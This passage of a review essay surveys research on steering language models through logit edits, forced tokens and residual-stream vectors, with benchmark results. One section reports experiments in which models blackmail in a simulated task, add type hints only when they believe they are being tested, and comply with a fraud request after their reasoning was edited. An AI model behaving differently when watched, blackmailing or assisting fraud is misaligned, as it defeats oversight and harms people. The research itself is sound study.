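Dividing by the standard error keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance. At each step, the SWAI method takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies the odds of a boosted token against any token that wasn't boosted by about 4.5. The scores are fixed and only the candidates depend on the context, so SWAI is close to a static logit edit.

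An and colleagues compared SWAI with a written instruction and with two older methods, GeDi and DExperts, which compute a logit edit from the context with the help of other trained models. DExperts, for example, adds the difference between the logits of one model trained on the desired kind of text and another trained on the opposite kind. GPT-4o judged which of three classes each text belonged to. The share of texts in the intended class was, in per cent:

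| Attribute and model | Prompt | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 39.0 | 35.1 | 84.5 |
| Reading level, Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9 | 37.7 | 15.6 | 71.1 |
| Politeness, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 22.1 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| Politeness, Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5 | 15.6 | 71.4 | 79.2 |

Prompting is a weaker baseline here than it looks, because both models are base models, not trained to follow instructions. Prompting a model with that training would probably work much better. The evidence that the steering itself works is more convincing, since three human annotators recognised the intended reading level in 78 per cent of elementary texts, 63 per cent of intermediate ones and 73 per cent of advanced ones.

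The scores in the table matter more than whether there is a push at all. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they aimed for elementary texts but used the scores for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. Accuracy also depended on the size of the push, rising from 64.7 per cent when they added 1.0 to 84.5 per cent when they added 1.5, then falling at larger values.

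Toxicity was harder to steer. When the task called for a toxic continuation, the prompt produced one in 0.5 per cent of cases, SWAI in 38.5 per cent and DExperts in 58.3 per cent, though DExperts had more false positives. Whether a sentence is toxic often depends on who it is about and what came before, which a table of single tokens can't capture. Steering politeness also worsened the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is to a language model, from 18.6 to 25.9.

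The value-guided rule explains when a static edit can work. Cohen and colleagues show that one fixed bias δ(w) is ideal if, for every beginning s,

log Z(s, w) = δ(w) + c(s)

The beginning of the text may change how well it is going overall, through c(s), but must not change which tokens are better than others. Reading level roughly meets this condition, since a difficult word makes almost any sentence harder. The answer to a sum does not, because whether the digit 7 is right depends on the problem.

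Cohen and colleagues nevertheless learned a static bias for solving problems, with one number for each of the 128,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They let the model answer practice questions and sampled positions from its answers. For each token, they then computed

Ẑ(w) = average of [1 if the token is w and the answer is correct, otherwise 0] / P(w | text before it)

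Dividing by the probability corrects for the model writing some tokens far more often than others. The bias is the logarithm of Ẑ(w), after adding a small constant so that a few lucky or unlucky answers don't produce an extreme value. None of this requires access to the model's internals.

On MATH, the bias raised accuracy from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent over 5,000 problems. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 33.9 to 34.8 per cent, well within the margin of error. On GPQA, it rose from 22.2 to 28.9 per cent, but that is only three more correct answers out of 45.

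The bias promoted mathematical delimiters, digits, phrases that open a solution and a marker that ends the answer, which helps explain the gain. It suppressed tokens used to restate the question or digress into a lesson. The bias can't indicate which theorem to use. This model's accuracy was low without steering, and the checking program counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't find it, so part of the gain may come from answers that were easier to find.

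Cohen and colleagues also trained a bias to shorten answers. On MATH, it reduced the average answer from 941 to 864 tokens, about 8 per cent. Training about ten million additional weights with reinforcement learning reduced the average to 466. A static bias can make a model stop earlier and skip introductions, but which steps of a derivation are unnecessary depends on the problem.

A static bias provably improves the average reward if it is close enough to the ideal edit, but the condition is strict. For a right-or-wrong reward and answers of 2,048 tokens, the guarantee applies only if the length of the error vector across the whole vocabulary stays below about 0.016 at every step. Real biases surely have much larger errors, so the evidence that they work comes from the experiments.

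### A word or a sentence in the right place

An output edit can also change content when made at a point where the text could go in different directions. The chosen token becomes part of the context for every later step, so it keeps affecting the text without further edits. In the shipwreck example, editing only the opening raised the share of shipwrecks from 17 to 43 per cent, and forcing the sea opening would raise it to 80 per cent.

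In a real example of this, Sinii and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate with the word "To". The word taught the model no mathematics, but presumably led it into a way of writing solutions that it already used some of the time and that more often reached the right answer. When they retrained their last-layer vectors on a different set of problems, the vectors again favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama, so the choice of word wasn't specific to one dataset.

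A whole sentence gives more control than a word because it can state a conclusion. Researchers tested this by inserting prepared sentences into the chain of thought of three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. They tried to influence five behaviours, such as whether a model resorts to blackmail in a simulated task and whether it treats a situation as a test. They compared three edits:

1. Insert the steering sentence at random points, on average about once in every tenth of the reasoning.
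2. Wait for a telltale phrase, such as "Wait, but", and replace it with the steering sentence.
3. Wait for the phrase and have the model rewrite the passage, up to ten times, until the phrase is gone.

Random insertion worked best for most of the behaviours and improved on a carefully optimised prompt alone. It added sentences to the context that the model would not have written. Rewriting had no clear effect on any of the behaviours. Like a word ban, it leaves the model to choose the replacement, and here the replacement mostly expressed the same intention in other words.

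One of the models had been trained to add type hints, which are notes on the kind of data a program handles, only when it believed it was being tested. It began to reason "Wait, but the user mentioned Wood Labs", a sign of a test. When the researchers replaced the first two words with "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation", the model wrote its code without type hints. In another case, DeepSeek R1 went back to refusing a request for help with fraud after one replacement but complied after two. Its return to refusing resembles how Claude Opus 4.5 often abandoned an opening that argued against its preference, and its compliance after the second replacement suggests that repeating an edit can overcome some of these reversals.

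Harmful requests also gave the method the most trouble. Without an additional instruction in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 refused so quickly that there was hardly any reasoning to edit, and all three methods failed almost every time. The researchers later examined 30 failures of the replacement method on such requests. In 83 per cent, the detector had missed the telltale phrase because the model had worded it differently. In the other 17 per cent, the reasoning had changed as intended but the final answer didn't follow it. Most of these failures thus came from not finding the right place to edit, though a few fit the idea that the text doesn't fully determine the answer.

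### When the future value comes from inside the model

SWAI takes its scores from labelled texts, and Cohen and colleagues take theirs from finished answers, so neither method needs access to the steered model's internal activations. Hu and colleagues instead use a value model, a separate transformer that predicts the quality of the finished answer from an unfinished one. It computes this prediction in its own residual stream. The edit is still applied to the steered model's logits, but the value model has already done much of the internal computation that a residual-stream edit would leave to the steered model's own layers.

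Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, took the estimate from the steered model itself. They first measured how much single tokens affect mathematical reasoning. At 500 points where Qwen3-1.7B was especially uncertain, they took every next token with a probability of at least 1 per cent and had the model finish the solution 128 times after each. On average, the best candidate at a point led to the correct answer 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst. They had chosen problems of medium difficulty, where such differences are easiest to see.

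For pairs with a clear difference in value, the model's own next-token probabilities identified the better candidate with an AUROC of only 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe did somewhat better, at 0.587. It used only four numbers from the output of one MLP, recorded after the model had processed the candidate token but before it had written anything more. Its score was the best from many combinations of layer and probe size, so it is probably a little optimistic, but probes with shuffled labels stayed at chance.

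Yang and colleagues then used a similar probe to choose tokens while the model wrote. On 100 new problems, they let it pick the highest-scoring candidate at up to 64 uncertain positions, and sampled 128 continuations from the resulting text. The share of correct answers was:

| How the token was chosen | Correct answers (%) | Gain over ordinary sampling, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.2 | – |
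| Most likely candidate | 50.6 | 0.4 (−3.5 to 4.2) |
| Random candidate | 51.8 | 1.6 (−2.0 to 5.3) |
| Candidate with the highest probe score | 54.5 | 4.3 (0.6 to 8.3) |

The probe probably improves on ordinary sampling, but the gain may be small. It beats picking a candidate at random by only 2.7 points, and the intervals are too wide to be confident in that difference.

The edit in this experiment is a forced token, but the token is chosen using information from the model's internal activations. The edit's success is therefore no evidence that the output alone contains enough information to steer by. The experiment also shows that a readout can be useful whether or not it provides control. Yang and colleagues only had to compare the four numbers for different candidates and choose a token accordingly, without changing the numbers or showing that later layers use them.

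The logits include some of this information. Blondel and colleagues show that in a perfectly trained model, each logit is the sum of an immediate score for the token and a value for everything that could follow it. The model has to compute both from the text so far. But this value reflects how likely the possible continuations are in the training data, so a continuation can have a high value without leading to a correct answer. Steering toward any other goal requires a value specific to that goal, which has to be supplied separately. The near-chance result for next-token probabilities suggests that Qwen3-1.7B's activations contain a little information about this missing value that its logits don't express.

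## What residual-stream steering changes, and when it fails

When a steering vector makes a model give the intended answer, it may have changed an internal state that the model uses to compute what follows. Or it may have only made that answer more likely, much as a logit edit does, without changing that state. The answer looks the same in both cases, so a successful edit doesn't show that the vector changed a plan.

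### Supplying a state or pushing towards an answer

Suppose a model keeps a running total of 12, and someone edits the residual stream to change that total to 20. The model should then answer 25 if the next instruction is to add 5, and 40 if it is to double the total. An edit that only makes "25" a more likely output would do so after either instruction.

More generally, let s be the current state, s̃ the state that the edit should put in its place, and u(m, s) the correct result of applying an operation m to s. Then

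state-supplying edit: the model gives u(m, s̃), whichever operation m comes next

answer-pushing edit: the model favours the same answer, whichever operation m comes next

Telling the two apart requires a task with a known state and a known rule for updating it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces such a task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 28 layers, to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. A state consists of a region, which has four possible values, and a phase, written P or R. The region depends only on which moves have occurred. The phase is a hidden bit that also depends on their order, so the model has to update it move by move. For example, the moves Q and T lead to the same region in either order but to opposite phases. The update rules come from two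 small mathematical groups, Q8 and D8, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each.

The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a correct record of all states up to the current one, ending in phase R, for example.
2. At that R, the researchers edit the residual stream at layer 12 so that it represents the same region with phase P.
3. They leave the visible R in the text.
4. The model predicts the phase after the next move.

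The edit is a difference of means:

h ← h + Π[μ(region, P) − μ(region, R)]

where μ is the average residual stream for a state, and Π keeps only the part in a 16-dimensional subspace that separates the phases.

The model applied the next move to the edited phase in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and 91% under the D8 rules. With random edits of the same rank, it did so in about 2% of cases. Guessing between two phases would give 50%, so the model kept computing from the original phase after random edits.

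In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move to one that leads to the opposite phase. The model's prediction changed with the move, whereas a fixed push towards P would still have produced P. The phase required by the actual move came up more often than the one required by the other move, by 0.57 for Q8 and 0.68 for D8. They also pasted in a state from another run in which a different move came next. The model applied the current move in 80 per cent of cases for Q8 and 90 per cent for D8, instead of repeating what had followed in the other run.

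In both groups, reversing the phase before a move always reverses the phase after it, so the tests can't show whether an edit writes a new phase or makes later layers reverse their next result. In either case, later layers combine the edit with the move, which an answer-pushing edit can't make them do.

The text showed R throughout, so the edit had to act through the cache path. For Q8, blocking one attention link at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next phase, removed 94 per cent of the effect. For D8, blocking four such links removed about 69 per cent. The edit also worked when the model wrote the states itself. Among runs that were correct up to the edited token, the final answer followed the edited phase in 72 per cent for Q8 and 85 per cent for D8.

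Agreement was 0.93 and 0.94 in a second model, Mistral-7B, but stayed close to chance in models trained on the same moves and final answers without the intermediate states. The editable state therefore came from training on written intermediate states, and a model without such training may have nothing comparable to edit.

### The natural-activation test

Shih and colleagues then tested whether ordinary steering vectors work the same way. They used function vectors, built here from the average outputs of a few attention heads. In the Q8 model, such a vector produced the intended next phase in 64 per cent of new cases, compared with 80 per cent for the direct edit. But only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the direct edit used. So the vector made a largely different change, although later layers may have converted it into the same state.

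In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish. A correct prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. A shuffled prompt contained the same examples with their answers mixed up, so it no longer demonstrated the task. For each model, the researchers first chose a layer and strength at which the function vector worked well.

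All edits acted on the last token of the shuffled prompt. For each edit, they measured the gain in

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

and divided the average gain by that of a reference edit. The reference replaced the last token's vector with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and at every later layer. This comes close to running the correct prompt, because it also replaces the vector from which the model computes the logits.

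| Edit to the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, at all later layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| State from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled down to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
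| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Directly inserting the state that the correct prompt produces had less than 2 per cent of the reference effect, and so did adding a steering vector as long as the natural difference between the two prompts. This suggests that steering does not work by recreating that state. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, the vector for the other task worked about as well as the right one, so much of the gain there had little to do with the past tense.

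Steering can therefore work without recreating the state the model would have formed itself. That state probably failed because, at layer 7 or 8, the last token hadn't yet gathered enough information about the task from the examples. In the later layers, the last token could still attend to the examples, but they were shuffled.

Another test counts against the idea that the vector simply rewrites the task. Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a state of its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This test has a weakness, since the layers in between may already have removed part of the vector, in which case subtracting all of it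 pushes the model in the opposite direction.

They also had the models answer with arbitrary labels and swapped which label stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models mostly followed the swap, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with it, so the vector wasn't acting as a general signal for "the correct answer".

The result covers one task and one layer in each of two models, and Shih and colleagues chose these settings because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show that steering always works this way. For instance, the rhyme vectors were close to natural size, and in Gemma-3-27B the natural state at the line break was often sufficient.

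Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue more broadly, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, that steering a model into harmful behaviour doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. The possible prompts form a countable set, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. They prove that a steered activation almost surely matches none of these points, even when the steering vector is a difference of means. Their caution is reasonable, but the theorem only rules out exact equality, so it applies even to a vector too small to change a single word. The vector's size relative to natural changes in activations is a better measure of how unusual the steered state is.

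### Invented facts and repetition

Large vectors also affect the quality of the text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tried to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries with difference-of-means vectors. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on chats, news articles and scientific papers, at steering strengths from −5 to 5.

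Moderate steering strengths worked for everything except toxicity. In a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the average sentiment score of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

Above a strength of about 2, the models' summaries began to include invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, presumably because simplifying a sentence doesn't require changing the facts, while making bad news cheerful sometimes does.

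Toxicity hardly rose below a steering strength of 2, and at that strength the text often repeated toxic words in a loop. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Larger models' summaries stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that damaged those of smaller models.

Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about the same control in large ones. Combining prompting and steering worked best. In Gemma 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at tokens where the residual stream already resembled the positive examples, which reduced both the damage and the control.

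### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Steering can also fail because the model returns to the original subject. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics, such as how to calculate a probability. At every generated token, they amplified a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

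In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The new explanation scored 75, although it still mentioned Snell's law, which is about light. The steering vector was active throughout. McKenzie and colleagues call this kind of recovery "endogenous steering resistance".

The models rarely corrected themselves under steering. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered answers and improved in 3.8 per cent, while the four smaller models improved in less than 1 per cent. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where a model drifts back to the subject without comment. The models also differ in training and design, so the comparison doesn't show that size matters.

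The model can recover from steering without detecting the vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings of steered answers to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering, and about 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, much as models sometimes moved away from forced openings that went against their preferences.

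It is harder to explain why the model then stays on topic. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 answers in which the model had recovered and compared three continuations, all with the vector active. Average relevance was 8.7 with no text to continue from, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 in the text that followed the model's own correction. They conclude that the on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But the comparison favours the model's own corrections, because the researchers selected those 447 answers for having improved and didn't apply the same selection to the other continuations.

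Internal features contribute to the recovery. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues got a much larger effect by telling the model in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Restarts rose to 31.7 per cent, and the share of improved answers rose to 14.8 per cent. Most answers still didn't recover, so this kind of resistance explains only a small share of steering failures.

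### The same method in different models

In most failures, the vector has little useful effect. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks, such as antonyms and capital cities, in up to 36 models from 14 families. They added the vector while the model processed a prompt without examples, then compared its accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. They also tested task vectors, which replace the residual stream with the state from a prompt with examples.

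| Method | Reaches 50% of five-example accuracy | Reaches 90% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of model-task pairs | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues searched over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads and report the highest score, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Even so, in about a quarter of the pairs, no setting reached half of the five-example accuracy. They found no clear pattern in the models' architectures that would predict where a vector works.

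Nadaf's more favourable results for function vectors don't contradict these, because they rest on a much lower threshold for success.

Output edits can be just as unreliable. Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which changes the output distribution to favour tokens whose probability has grown most between an earlier layer and the last. Its inventors had reported that it made the first Llama models' answers more truthful. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models, using the best settings for each. Accuracy on one set of questions about common misconceptions rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three.

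Training can affect whether steering works, even when the architecture stays the same. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 questions that invite typical errors of judgement, such as ignoring how common something is. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a probe's direction changed how often it made these errors on the three most effective kinds of question, from 31 per cent at one end of the steering range to 69 per cent at the other. The same procedure moved the rate by only about 5 percentage points, with no consistent direction, in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A probe could still read the distinction in that model.

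Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to fixed vectors of this kind and don't rule out that stronger or more flexible edits could work. Reasoning models did respond to some steering in the experiments on reasoning length and tool calls. The failure is therefore better evidence against reusing one model's steering method on another than against steering reasoning models.

### Steering compared with prompting

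*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with simply asking for a concept in the prompt. For each text, a language model awarded 0 to 2 points for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

The benchmark gives a 0 to text that lacks the concept and to text that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction, so it measures control and side effects together. Averaged over two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. Steering with a difference-of-means vector scored 0.239, and steering with features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.165.

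Here the prompt steered the model better than the steering vectors did. But a prompt also acts through the model's internal states, so this result is not evidence for output edits.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, turned this into a method. They took an answer that a model had written under a steering prompt and ran it twice, once with that prompt and once without. The difference is the change that the prompt makes at each token i of the answer:

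Δ(i) = h(i, with the steering prompt) − h(i, without it)

The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is equally strong everywhere. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the current residual stream:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

They report that it outperformed earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench.

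Other replies had already narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did so by training vectors on preferences between answers. When used to suppress a concept, these vectors also held up against attacks in the user's text that overcame a prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trained vectors that act only on the prompt and found that steering still improved with a larger model when prompting no longer did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines after all, which is plausible given how much Arad and colleagues improved the score just by selecting better features.

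The most extensive comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It tested 19 steering methods, including those of Heyman and Vandeputte and of Wu and colleagues, against two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of each method where possible and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. In both models they tested, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the better kind of prompting without also causing more side effects. In the 9-billion-parameter model, Heyman and Vandeputte's edit at all layers raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but measurably weakened other abilities. Side effects generally grew with control. When the requests were in other languages, the vectors often still produced the concept,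 but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

These results may not apply to every kind of steering. Yang and colleagues used the same Gemma 2 models as AxBench and again took their concepts from sparse-autoencoder features. They made all their single-layer edits at layer 20, though the best layer can vary with the model and the concept. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that AxBench's concepts are often too fine-grained and poorly organised, and that its test prompts were not designed for particular concepts. Braun and colleagues found that steering gave small models more control than prompting did over a broad property such as sentiment.

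### What remains of the claim

Residual-stream edits are well established as a way to steer text, and the phase experiment shows that later layers can compute from an edited value as they would from their own. There is much less evidence that successful steering rewrites the model's plan. Testing this requires an experiment that varies what comes after the edit, and few steering studies include one. It is also hard to predict how well a vector will work in an untested model, and where steering gives good control, a prompt may give the same control with fewer drawbacks.

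How residual-stream steering compares with output edits is still largely unknown. Yang and colleagues didn't test any logit edits, and McKenzie and colleagues didn't check whether models also recover from logit edits that favour an unrelated subject. In the phase task, the obvious alternative is to force the model to write P instead of R. If the model then continued from P as often as it does after the residual-stream edit, the main advantage of the residual-stream edit would be that it leaves the text unchanged.

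## Choosing where, when and how to intervene

Where to intervene depends largely on what someone wants to change in a text. A program can remove commas at the output without any information about the model's internal state, but it can't prevent refusals in the same way because no fixed list of tokens separates refusals from other answers.

### Matching the edit to the target

Cai and colleagues included five format rules in RealControlBench: write only in lowercase, answer in one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" The models saw only the user's question, so steering alone had to produce the format. A program checked whether the answer followed the rule, and a language model checked whether it was coherent and addressed the question.

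Averaged over the five rules, the best internal method succeeded in 28 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 90 to 96 per cent for stating the rule in the prompt. No internal method produced the fixed ending in any of the three models. A likely reason is that a constant vector pushes in the same direction at every token, while this rule requires one exact string at the end.

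The benchmark doesn't include an output edit, but one would suit several of these rules. Banning every token that contains a comma would remove all commas. A program can add the closing sentence by forcing that sentence's tokens when the model is about to end the answer. Ending with a relevant question is harder because the right words depend on the answer.

A static logit edit works for a target like reading level, as SWAI showed, because the same tokens help in nearly every context. Steering refusals requires an edit that depends on the context, either in the residual stream or at the output, because "No" is a refusal after one question and a helpful answer after another.

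A prompt also acts upstream and is usually the first thing to try, but it can fail when the instruction goes against what the model usually does. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) found that prompting worked well for getting models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering worked better than prompting for getting them to write the answer as plain text, possibly because models tend to box such answers anyway.

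### Whether the task still succeeds

The rest of RealControlBench tests whether steering helps a model complete a task. In the tool-use part, the model has to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. A scripted follow-up then supplies whatever was missing, and the model has to make the right call. Other parts cover longer tasks with several tool calls, mathematics problems, shorter reasoning, and recognising unsafe commands. Cai and colleagues compared six internal methods with prompting in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The results for Qwen3-8B include:

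| Measure (%) | No steering | Prompt | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules followed | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| First tool decision correct | 32.0 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| First decision and follow-up both correct | 13.0 | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| Longer tool tasks completed | 8.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| MATH500 problems solved | 81.4 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| Change in reasoning length | 0 | −41.5 | −3.2 |
| Commands correctly judged safe or unsafe | 37.2 | 46.9 | 48.3 |

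The last column makes steering look better than it is, because it uses the best method for each row separately. For example, the method with the best first decisions succeeded in only 16.3 per cent of cases when the follow-up was also counted. Several of the gains are also small. The lead over prompting on longer tool tasks is six conversations out of 600, and the best internal methods' gains on MATH500 are between two and nine problems out of 280 across the three models.

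A study should measure more than the property it targets, as experiments on reasoning length show most clearly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a difference-of-means vector shortened the reasoning by 19 per cent, but accuracy fell from 50.6 to 30.6 per cent. A prompt shortened the reasoning by 30 per cent and left accuracy at 47.2 per cent.

### Early and brief edits

Most steering studies add their vector at every generated token. Zhu and Zhu added it only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusals, sentiment, politeness and the two answer formats. The short edits often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the models' general accuracy. They also influenced the format of the final answer, which the model wrote after its reasoning, long after the edit had ended.

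Part of their theory explains how a stronger push at one token can replace weaker pushes at many. For a single attention head, adding a vector with strength λ at every position in a set S has roughly the same effect as adding it at one position j with strength

β = λ · (sum of a(i) over all positions i in S) / a(j)

where a(i) is the attention the head gives to position i. If a head attended equally to 128 positions, a strength of 0.1 at each would correspond to 12.8 at one of them. The formula assumes that the attention weights hardly change, which becomes less plausible as β grows. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their strengths by experiment. They tried only four for simple vector addition, each ten times the last, so the comparison may partly depend on which method's best strength happened to be close to one of these values.

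They also don't establish whether the brief edit's effect lasts through the cache or through the words it produces. In one of their examples, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse, but the word "Sorry" alone might have been enough to cause the refusal.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect on reasoning. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer grade-school mathematics problems directly, then amplified one sparse-autoencoder feature at the first generation step. Accuracy rose from 24.5 to 73.3 per cent, close to the 79.3 per cent the model reached when asked to reason step by step. Amplifying random features instead gave 26.1 per cent on average.

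The edit quickly lost its effect as it was moved to later steps. Amplifying ten features instead of one made the loss more gradual. Timing matters especially here because a direct answer may be only about three tokens long, so a later edit has little or nothing left to change. The early edit also changed the most likely first token from a number or symbol to "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. Forcing "Let" in an unsteered run would show how much of the gain came from that word.

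However, early edits aren't always best. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained small edits to selected attention heads and other components, and compared applying them only to the prompt with applying them throughout. In one task, models had to answer from a supplied text that contradicted what they had learned in training. In the other, they wrote summaries, which a judge compared with human ones.

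| Task and model | Measure (%) | Prompt only | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Llama-3-8B | Right answer appears in the output | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Questions, Llama-3-8B | Output is exactly the right answer | 64.7 | 0.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2-7B | Right answer appears in the output | 66.8 | 83.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2-7B | Output is exactly the right answer | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| Summaries, GPT-J-6B | Preferred to the human summary | 52.8 | 61.7 |
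| Summaries, LION-Llama-3-8B | Preferred to the human summary | 82.8 | 79.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, continuous steering produced the right answer about as often as the prompt-only edit, but always surrounded it with other text. An edit that stops after the prompt lets the model finish normally. The summaries show no consistent advantage for either timing.

How the vector is trained also matters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* found that prompt-only vectors could beat vectors applied throughout on AxBench when their direction and strength were trained together. Someone who tests a prompt-only edit with a vector tuned for continuous use may therefore underestimate what prompt-only edits can do.

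A third option for reasoning models is to steer only the reasoning, not the final answer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), this gave broadly similar results to steering all generated tokens in several decision tasks, though the comparison used a single, fairly large steering strength. Changing when to steer does not help if the steering direction is unhelpful. *ChainSearch* (2026) tried to steer a model towards correct reasoning with different methods, components and positions. Stronger edits changed more answers, but improved some and worsened others, with no common pattern of improvement.

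### Steering only some tokens

Another way to reduce side effects is to make fewer edits and spread them over the whole answer. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose at random, for each token, whether to add the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity that continuous steering achieved. Steering towards fear or sadness required more tokens, and steering 70 per cent of them gave over 75 per cent of the full effect. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, as one would expect if stronger edits can partly make up for fewer edits.

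Steering only a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start worked less well. This doesn't contradict Zhu and Zhu, because in this experiment one coin flip decided whether to steer each text's block at all. At a nominal rate of 50 per cent, half of the texts had no steering, which lowered the average.

The same group then chose the tokens deliberately, in *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026). All the methods they compared used the same vector, strength and share of steered tokens, so only the timing differed. The simpler of their two methods projects the current residual stream onto the steering direction and steers where the projection is lowest, since those tokens have furthest to go. The other also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short:

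e(t) = target − projection at token t

ē(t) = (1 − β)·ē(t−1) + β·e(t)

probability of steering token t = p₀ + κ₁·e(t) + κ₂·ē(t), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here β sets how quickly earlier tokens lose weight in the average, and the constants p₀, κ₁ and κ₂ set how often the method steers and how strongly it responds. A passage that stays off target for a while therefore gets more steering than a single off-target word.

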